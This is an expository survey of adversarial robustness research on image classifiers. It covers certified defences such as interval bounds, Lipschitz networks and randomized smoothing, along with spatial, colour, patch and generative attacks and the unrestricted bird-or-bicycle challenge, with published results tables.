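Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic puts its output between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Limits computed this way are always valid, but they can be far too wide. If two units both copy a, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up over the layers, so designers add a term to the training loss that rewards tight limits.

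According to *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), CROWN-IBP was the leading method of this kind for CIFAR-10. Its best published models had certified accuracies of 47.5% at 2/255 and 29.2% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD, but it had no certificate.

### Limiting how far the output can move

The third method uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network's scores can move at most L times as far as its input, a wide gap between the top two scores cannot close until the input has moved some distance. In L2, the certified radius is

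R = (top score − second score) / (L√2)

The factor of √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount. With scores of 2.4 and 1.0 and L = 1, the radius is (2.4 − 1.0)/√2 ≈ 0.99. The divisor is 2L for the L∞ norm and L for the L1 norm, with L measured in the same norm.

Most standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the easily computed bound on it is too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Twenty layers with constants of 1.5 give a bound above 3,300, which shrinks the radius in the example from 0.99 to 0.0003. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1 and train the network so that its top score is well above the others.

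Many of these layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its L2 norm. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates such matrices directly during training, so they stay orthogonal without a separate correction in every forward pass. Rotation can change other norms. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which has the same L2 norm but a 41% larger L∞ norm. This is probably one reason Lipschitz certificates are mostly in L2.

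A Lipschitz certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and has no sampling error. The method is hard to extend to transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no fixed constant limits how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues found no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

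### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm also guarantees a radius in the other norms, because every ball contains smaller balls of other shapes. If each of d values changes by ε, the L2 size of the change is ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. The L2 radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of 1.16/388, or about 0.76/255.

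| Certificate | Guaranteed L1 | Guaranteed L2 | Guaranteed L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 1.16, CIFAR-10 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 5.3/255 |
| L2 of 1.16, ImageNet | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.76/255 |
| L∞ of 8/255, either | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| L1 of 4, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.33/255 |
| L1 of 4, ImageNet | 4 | 0.010 | 0.007/255 |

An L∞ radius of 0.76/255 is less than one brightness step, so in an ordinary image file, the only picture within that distance is the original. The L2 certificate is still useful against attackers who change fewer values, since it covers one-step changes to as many as about 88,000 of the image's 150,528 values.

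Converting an L∞ certificate to L2 loses just as much. A certificate at the standard L∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard 0.5, because an attacker could put the whole change into a single value.

An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 6.1 to cover RobustBench's ImageNet L∞ budget of 4/255. If 99% of the votes under random noise go to the same class, certifying that radius takes noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

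### Why noise works badly for L∞

In 2020, three groups showed that other kinds of noise mostly cannot give similar guarantees for the L∞ norm. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that such noise would give them for other norms.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each value. Its argument relies on a classifier that adds up all the values. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. With σ = 0.5, the noise largely cancels out, and the sum varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194. An attacker who raises every value by 1/255 shifts the sum by 150,528/255 ≈ 590, about three standard deviations. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of values, while the noise in the sum grows only with the square root of that number.

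This implies an upper limit on the L∞ radius for any noise of this type. At σ = 0.5, with a vote of 99% to 1%, the limit is 2.3/255. Gaussian noise achieves 0.76/255, so changing the noise could increase the radius by at most a factor of about three, which would still leave it below 4/255.

Noise drawn uniformly between −b and b for each value, which fills a cube shaped like the L∞ ball, does far worse. Shifting the cube by r along one axis reduces its overlap with the original by only a fraction r/2b, regardless of the number of dimensions, but shifting it along the diagonal, as an L∞ attacker does, reduces the overlap in every dimension at once. With the same σ of 0.5, the certified L∞ radius stays below 0.003/255 regardless of the vote.

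The same geometry means uniform noise works very well for L1, where the attacker's most extreme perturbations each change a single coordinate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives the best noise shape for each norm: a cube for L1 and a sphere for L2. On ImageNet at an L1 radius of 4, uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 14% to 25%, and an additional training technique raised it to 39%. The best shape for L∞ is a many-sided solid too complicated to sample from, but a sphere approximates it well, which again favours Gaussian noise.

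In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the noise is independent for each value. They proved that, for a fixed L∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the variance of the noise in at least 99% of the values must grow in proportion to d, the number of values. They concluded that smoothing can do little better than dividing an L2 radius by √d. Yang and colleagues proved a similar limit even for noise that varies from image to image.

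These theorems cover methods that use only the label probabilities. A method that collects more information about f can avoid their limits, but the one Yang and colleagues describe is about 100 times slower.

Extra pixels that only add resolution also do less harm than the formulas suggest. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image gives a 56-pixel-wide image with a quarter of the noise. If σ can grow in proportion to the image's width, the certified L∞ radius stays about the same instead of shrinking, though higher resolution still doesn't solve the problem.

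### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi and colleagues attacked certified classifiers by leaving the ball altogether. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change that is large in every norm but hard to notice, and that makes the model not only mislabel the image but also issue a certificate for the wrong label. For a chosen wrong label ȳ, it minimizes

L(x + δ, ȳ) + λ_c · C(δ) + λ_tv · TV(δ) + λ_s · Dissim(δ)

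The first term is the model's loss for label ȳ, and the λs set the weights of three penalties:

- C penalizes colour shift, measured by the average size of the change in each of the red, green and blue channels.
- TV, for total variation, penalizes roughness. It grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts.
- Dissim penalizes differences between the changes to the three channels, so the attack lightens or darkens pixels instead of tinting them.

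Darkening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 adds only 0.03 to the first penalty, before weighting, and nothing to the second or third. Yet the change has an L2 norm of about 5.5, eleven times the standard budget.

Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. This favors images that f mislabels under nearly all noise, and such images get a large certified radius. The attack runs for 300 steps on each wrong label and keeps the most successful result. One altered photograph of a black swan was certified as a hook.

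On the CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifier was willing to label, the attack always succeeded. A stricter version, which adds one greyscale pattern to all three channels, succeeded on 98.5%. The average certified radii were:

| Data | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
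| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images received wrong labels with larger certified radii than natural images had. On ImageNet this held only at the lowest noise level, and barely, though Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as the general result. At the other two noise levels, attacked images had radii nearly 40% smaller than those of natural images, so a user who required a large radius would reject many of them. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels, and a fuller search might have found larger radii.

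The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP models, using their training term for tight intervals as its loss. *Breaking certified defenses* states in its text that roughly 15% of attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label at a budget of 2/255, but its results table implies about half. The figures below are based on the table and averaged over each group of models.

| Budget and models | Natural images: right label, certified | Attacked images: wrong label, certified |
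|---|---|---|
| 2/255, nine small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255, eight large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255, nine small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255, eight large | 29% | 33% |

In every row, attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received them for right ones.

The certificate for the altered swan correctly guarantees that every image within its radius also gets the label "hook". Any certificate for the original photograph is also true, because the altered version lies outside its radius. Neither certificate shows whether someone altered the picture before the model received it.

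A certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 still means that an attacker who starts from a random test image and stays within that distance will fail at least 49% of the time. But the people running a system see only the image that arrives. A certificate for that image covers a ball around it, not around the image the attacker started from, so it doesn't indicate that the label is right.

It is less certain how normal the altered images look, because Ghiasi and colleagues offer example images as evidence rather than a study of viewers. But the spoofed certificates do not depend on the change being subtle, since an attacker who does not need to hide the change could make it even larger.

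### Several norms at once

A certificate with a large enough radius in one norm covers several standard budgets. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.74 would cover L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5. To cover L1 at 12 too, the radius would need to be √12, or about 3.46, because the worst such change moves twelve values from one end of their range to the other. No CIFAR-10 model has a certified radius close to that at a useful accuracy.

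*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, by Croce and Hein, introduces MMR-Universal, which trains for guarantees in only two norms, L1 and L∞, and derives guarantees for the other Lp norms from them. It was the first method to give provable guarantees for every Lp norm with p of at least 1.

It relies on the fact that ReLU networks divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a linear function in each. The part of a region that gets one particular label is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If that part contains both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball around an image, it must also contain every straight line from a point in one ball to a point in the other. This argument is a proof within one such region, while *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* later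 used the same geometry as a rule of thumb for training.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the resulting formula, which simplifies to a guaranteed L2 radius of √(ε₁ · ε∞) when the L1 radius ε₁ is a whole multiple of the L∞ radius ε∞. For ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. Without the blends, the two balls would guarantee only about 0.105 on an MNIST digit. The larger radius requires nothing extra at test time, but training must keep the borders of these regions away from the training images, which restricts what a network can learn.

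*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* addresses the union of L2 and L∞ directly. Its framework, CURE, includes three ways to combine the certified losses for the two norms during training.

### Rotations and colours

Rotating a picture slightly can take it far outside any certified norm ball, yet the rotated versions form a small, simple set described by a single number, the angle. Testing many angles doesn't prove that a classifier is robust to all of them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the attack fails at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees, it might still succeed somewhere in between.

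Semantify-NN places an extra layer in front of the network. The layer takes a rotation angle or colour setting as its input and produces the altered picture. An existing norm-based verifier can then treat the layer and the network as one larger network, and bound changes to the angle or colour setting instead of changes to the pixels.

The extra layer has to consist of operations that a verifier can handle. Brightness and contrast are easy. Each value x becomes (1 + c)·x + b, cut off at 0 and 1, and two ReLU units can do the cutting. Hue is less obvious. As the colour moves once around the colour wheel, from 0 to 6, the red component stays high, falls, stays at zero and rises again. Mohapatra and colleagues write this as

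red(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5)

At h = 1.5 this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and at h = 3 it gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

The alternative is to certify an L∞ ball large enough to contain every altered picture. To cover a brightness increase of 0.1, the ball would need a radius of about 25/255, and the verifier would have to account for every pattern of changes within it, not just uniform brightening. Mohapatra and colleagues found that their certificates were two to three orders of magnitude larger than those from this approach. Dividing the range of settings into short pieces and certifying each separately increased them by another 100% to 300%. They tested small networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

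There are few enough ways to shift a picture by whole pixels, or to cover part of it with a square patch, that a verifier can check them all. Another method of the time handled rotation, scaling and shearing by sampling transformations and solving a linear programme. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 successor, COMMIT, which certifies multi-sensor systems against semantic attacks.

These certificates cover only the transformations that their designers specified. A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees does not cover a 5-degree rotation with faint noise added, and Tramèr and Boneh's blended attacks used that kind of combination. Norms are still used here, but they measure the transformation's settings, such as the angle of rotation. The usual pixel budget is a special case in which every pixel value has its own setting.

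### Norms and radii in 2026

The strongest Lipschitz results of 2026 are still for small L2 radii. LipNeXt, trained with extra synthetic images, reached the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. The third column converts each radius by the √d rule for ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide.

| Data | L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
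| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 1.3/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 1.9/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.09/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Even the largest CIFAR-10 radius is below RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. It converts to an L∞ radius of 1.9/255, at which LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images. The best model trained with CROWN-IBP, an older method designed for L∞, certified 47.5% at 2/255. LipNeXt has about half a billion parameters and was trained on more data, so its higher figure is only weak evidence that its method is better.

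On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt up to two billion parameters and reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, 8 percentage points above earlier Lipschitz models. This is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for randomized smoothing in 2019 at the same radius. Unlike LipNeXt, however, smoothing leaves a small chance of error on each image and needs 100,000 runs of the network to certify an image, rather than one.

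## What happens when an attack leaves the norm ball?

A small rotation moves a photograph far outside every radius in the table above. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how often such a change fools a network and whether training against L∞ attacks helps.

### Rotations and shifts

They limited the movement itself instead of the change in pixel values. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), their attack moves the pixel at (u, v) to

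u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

Here θ is the angle of rotation, and δu and δv are the horizontal and vertical shifts. A pixel 10 places to the right of the centre, rotated by 30 degrees and shifted 3 places to the right, ends up at (11.66, 5). The attacker could rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and shift by up to roughly 10% of the image's width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

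Engstrom and colleagues searched these settings in three ways:

- Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 small steps that raise the network's loss, as PGD does with pixel values.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random settings and keeps the most damaging one.
- Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all.

The table shows the accuracy that each search left.

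| Data and network | Clean | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On digits, L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to shifts and rotations. Under grid search, the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Shifts account for most of the gap. When the attacker could only shift the image, the ordinary network scored 89.8% and the L∞-trained one 34.1%. The two scored about the same under rotation alone, at 71% and 72%.

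On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network was more accurate under attack than the standard one (6.0% against 2.8%), a small gain given that the training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. It was less accurate when the attacker could only rotate images (21.0% against 24.7%) or only shift them (59.0% against 66.2%).

Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, which might have removed information the networks needed. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the images on a larger black canvas to keep the corners in view, and trained new networks on them. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 6.6%, and the ImageNet network's fell to 15.4%, lower than without the canvas.

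### Why gradient search fails

The search method can change which network appears more robust. With gradient search, L∞ training slightly improved robustness on digits and greatly reduced it on CIFAR-10. With grid search, it reduced robustness on digits and improved it on CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues found that gradient attacks inside a norm ball reach nearly the same loss from many starting points. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A network might misread an image at 8 degrees, read it correctly at 12 and misread it again at 20. A search that climbs from a random start tends to stop at the nearest peak, and with only three numbers to adjust (the angle and two shifts), it has few ways to get past it. Digit images had fewer peaks, but they also had large flat regions where the search had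 no slope to follow.

An attacker who has only three numbers to choose can also try nearly every combination. By contrast, a grid with only two options for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would have 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits.

Engstrom and colleagues call spatial robustness a fundamentally different setting because gradients in it often miss the worst case by a wide margin. Both adversarial training and the usual tests rely on gradients to find something close to the worst case. The grid-search figures are also only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

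The attack needs little skill. A single random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9%, so a badly aimed camera could cause many of these errors. The worst-of-10 attack needs only the model's answers to ten images.

Training can make networks more robust to rotations. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 58.9%. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised it to 69.2%, with clean accuracy still at 91.3%. When Engstrom and colleagues also had the model vote over several random transformations of each input, accuracy reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

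### Rotation and noise together

In Tramèr and Boneh's blended attacks, the attacker splits one budget between rotation and noise. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, let the attacker use the full budget for each, first rotating and shifting the image and then adding L∞ noise.

They studied this attacker in a problem much like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong feature and many weak ones. They proved that no linear classifier exceeds 50% accuracy if the noise budget is twice the average size of a weak feature and a shift can move the strong feature to an eighth of all positions. Without an attack, a linear classifier can exceed 99% accuracy on the same problem.

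Networks are not linear, and some did better than the theorem might suggest. Rowe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In the table, "either" means that the attacker picks the more damaging attack type for each image, and "both" means that the attacker applies the two types together.

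| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | Rotation and shift | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Either | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Both | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| A random mix of all three attacks | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

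In Rowe's test, the L∞-trained network did worse against rotations and shifts than the ordinary one, the reverse of what Engstrom and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. The order was also reversed on digits, though both networks scored below 1%. The two studies used different networks, and Rowe's grid was coarser, with 12 angles instead of 31. The results give no reason to expect L∞ training to help or hurt consistently against rotations.

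Training on rotations and shifts did not protect the network against L∞ attacks either. The network was more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but it misclassified every image under such an attack.

The network trained against either attack lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when the attacker could choose between them, but fell to 14.3% accuracy when the attacker used both. Training on the combined attack alone did little better. The mixed training worked best, at 35.3% accuracy, but the network still misclassified nearly two images in three.

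### Smooth warps

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel its own small displacement, whereas a rotation moves every pixel by the same rule. Each pixel of the altered image takes its value from a displaced point in the original. If that point falls between pixels, the attack uses a weighted average of the nearest ones. Suppose a black pixel at the edge of a shape takes its value from a point 0.3 of a pixel toward its white neighbor. The new value is 70% black and 30% white, so the pixel changes from 0 to 0.3, which is almost ten times the L∞ budget of 8/255.

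The attack chooses the arrows f by minimizing

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term falls as the network's output moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label. The second adds up the differences in how neighbouring pixels move, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts uniformly and large when the picture tears. This smoothness penalty replaces the norm, and τ sets its weight.

Gradient search worked well here, producing the chosen wrong label at least 98.8% of the time against undefended digit and CIFAR-10 networks. The attacker can adjust hundreds of displacement vectors instead of three numbers, so gradient search probably struggles with rotations because they have so few settings, not because they move pixels.

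Against PGD-trained networks, warps succeeded 28% to 50% of the time on digits, and 32% and 49% on two CIFAR-10 networks. L∞ attacks within the training budget succeeded 1% to 9% of the time on digits and 14% to 23% on CIFAR-10. This comparison favours the warps, because the L∞ attacks had a hard limit and the warps had only a penalty.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how realistic the images looked. They showed 93 people pairs of photographs, one original and one warped, side by side for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. However, those images fooled an undefended network. Fooling a robust network may take larger warps, and the study does not cover how visible those would be.

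### A shift of one pixel

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) gave the attacker almost no freedom. They cropped a 224-pixel-wide image from a 256-pixel-wide photograph and shifted the crop by one pixel, much as if the camera had turned very slightly. The shift removes one column of pixels from one side of the image and adds a new column on the other.

Shifman and Weiss reported that a one-pixel shift can significantly change how leading models represent about 40% of test images. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image, which can then be used to choose a label. To judge significance, they used this list to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted how often an attacker could change which picture was the closest match. They also counted how often the label changed.

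| Model | Retrieved picture changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| open-CLIP | 43% | 15% | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% | 16% |

DINOv2 and open-CLIP learned from enormous image collections, and some researchers had hoped that scale alone would solve the problem. The 40% figure overstates the failure for classification. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change can swap the two closest matches. The label figures are easier to interpret, although some changes will correct a wrong label. An attacker can still change 7% of DINOv2's labels with a one-pixel shift, which is surprising.

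Shifman and Weiss also proposed a fix that needs no retraining. It scores every slightly smaller crop of the image by a fixed rule and passes only the top-scoring crop to the network. A one-pixel shift leaves nearly all the same crops available, so the top-scoring crop usually stays the same. With this step, an attacker who shifts the image by one pixel could change only 1.3% of DINOv2's labels, but the step also lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

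Other researchers have redesigned the networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) modifies a vision transformer, an image network that splits the picture into patches, so its output depends less on exact position. The modified network beat its competitors under both one-pixel-style crops and shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Of the competitors, the plain vision transformer was the most affected by crops but resisted fractional shifts better than several more elaborate designs, so a network's ranking can depend on which kind of tiny shift is tested.

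Tests of vision-language models, which take images and text together, show similar weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers 49 kinds of preset image alteration rather than attacks. Mild warping or resampling often lowered accuracy more than noise or colour changes that looked much worse. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) instead searches for wrinkle-like warps that mislead a given model, an idea close to that of Xiao and colleagues.

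Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked such models whether two pictures showed the same object when one might have been rotated or resized. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* reports that the answers were nearly perfect for photographs and art, but accuracy fell sharply for sketches and symbols, especially under rotation. The models may have succeeded on photographs by recognizing familiar things, without being able to judge rotation itself.

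### Colours and stickers

An attacker can also change an image's colours by a large amount and leave the object recognizable. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes each pixel by its hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (how bright it is), then shifts hue and saturation at random and leaves value alone. Moving the hue of a red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) a third of the way around the colour wheel turns it green (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The red and green channels each change by 0.6, about 19 times the standard L∞ budget.

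An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 5.7% of the recoloured images correctly. The method assumes that colour does not determine the label. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, because a blue frog is still a frog, but it would fail for a classifier that distinguishes lemons from limes.

Patch attacks make conspicuous changes to an image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printable sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster. When they photographed it on a table, the classifier labeled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. Like an L0 attack, a patch changes a limited number of pixels by any amount, but those pixels form one block, and the attacker designs them without seeing the scene. Norm-bounded attacks usually compute a new change for every image. Someone who downloads and prints a finished patch doesn't need access to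 the model or any knowledge of machine learning.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a certified defence against patches that works with any image classifier. By then, researchers had built patch attacks on systems that locate objects in images and others that analyse network traffic.

### Images with no original

All the attacks so far start from an existing picture or scene. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, produced adversarial images from scratch. They used a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into a new picture of that class. *AT-GAN* (2019) gives their objective, which starts from random numbers z⁰ and looks for a nearby z that minimizes

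(λ₁/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log C(y | G(z, y)) − max over y′ ≠ y of log f(y′ | G(z, y))

- The first term penalizes any of the m numbers that moves more than ε from its starting point.
- The second rewards pictures that a separate classifier C still assigns to class y.
- The third rewards pictures to which the attacked model f confidently gives some other label.

The first term is still a norm constraint, a soft L∞ limit. But it applies to the generator's input, and z⁰ is itself random, so it doesn't keep the result close to any existing image.

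The classifier C stands in for a person and can be wrong. *AT-GAN* points out that a picture C labels correctly may not look realistic, so people have to check the results.

### Bird or bicycle

Later in 2018, a contest used human judgement instead of a norm to decide which inputs were allowed. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) asked defenders to build a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. The announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* by Brown and Olsson (2018), suggests new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and generated images.

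Under the rules, attackers would get the model's code and trained parameters, and a single confident mistake would break a defence. A model could abstain on every picture an attacker sent, but to qualify it had to answer on at least 80% of a set of clean images and make no mistakes on the ones it answered. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would share the other half in smaller prizes for each defence they broke.

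Brown and Olsson's practical reason for dropping the starting image was that real attackers often face no rule requiring small modifications. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the contest's attackers supply their own input, which only has to carry the required content. Brown and colleagues also worried that defences against one type of attack kept failing against the next.

They also estimated what share of all possible ImageNet-sized pictures lies within an L∞ distance of 16 brightness steps of any test image. They put it at one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their formula gives about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither number is much use for judging the risk, because nearly all possible pictures are random static that nobody would call a bird.

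In a norm-bounded test, the altered picture inherits the label of the original. Without an original, somebody has to decide what each picture shows. A submission would count only if at least three people reviewed it and all of them answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. "Definitely" meant that they were confident nobody else would disagree. Pictures of a bird riding a bicycle were excluded. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and had to be real or look like a photograph of something real.

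Unanimous agreement gives a much wider definition than a norm ball, and a single image can still refute a defender's claim. But it is slow and costly to apply. The organizers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day and to have them judged once a week. It also can't produce a robust accuracy score, because there is no fixed set of starting images to average over. The result shows only whether a defence has been broken yet, and one that survives for 90 days may have done so only because few people tried to break it.

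Before the main contest, defenders had to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up: L∞ noise, L2 changes from the Boundary Attack, and a grid search over rotations and shifts. The contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the scores, which exclude the 20% of pictures on which a model is least sure. One ordinary network scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts but 1.6% against L∞ noise and 4.0% against L2 changes. In December 2019, an adversarially trained entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all three.

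Beating fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust, as Brown and colleagues had shown. They published a sham defence that adds random noise to the picture and rounds the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The noise disrupts the Boundary Attack and the rounding hides the gradient that the L∞ attack follows, but the model is no more robust. The defence did not stop the rotation and shift attack, because its grid search uses no gradients.

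After the December 2019 entry, the organizers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the full contest. There is no sign that they launched it. According to Good First Issue's project listing, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the code now belongs to the funder Open Philanthropy and was last changed in September 2020. Nobody has therefore found out whether any model could withstand unrestricted attacks for 90 days, even when it only has to tell birds from bicycles.

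### "Unrestricted" attacks since the contest

The term "unrestricted adversarial example" stayed in use after the contest, but *SCOOTER*'s definition again requires a starting image, which the model must label correctly. The model must get the altered version wrong, while people must give both versions the same label and rate them as about equally likely to be unmodified. This definition excludes the images that Song and colleagues made from scratch and most of what the contest would have allowed.

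Many recent attacks use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing it in many small steps. At each step, *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the attacked model's gradient to shift the picture towards a chosen wrong label. A reference picture can supply the content, but the method also works without one. Pushing more strongly towards the wrong label makes it harder to keep the picture faithful to its original, so *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) handles these two goals in separate stages.

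*NatADiff* (2025) and *TRAIL* (2025) both sort attacks by whether a norm limits them, which groups recolouring, warping and generated pictures together because none of them has such a limit. According to *TRAIL*, existing unrestricted attacks work very well when the attacker can see inside the model and poorly when not. Work on attacks without that access continues, for example in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026).

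*SCOOTER* includes one of the few tests of attacks that leave the norm ball on a defended model, an ImageNet network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. People rated each picture from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
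| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

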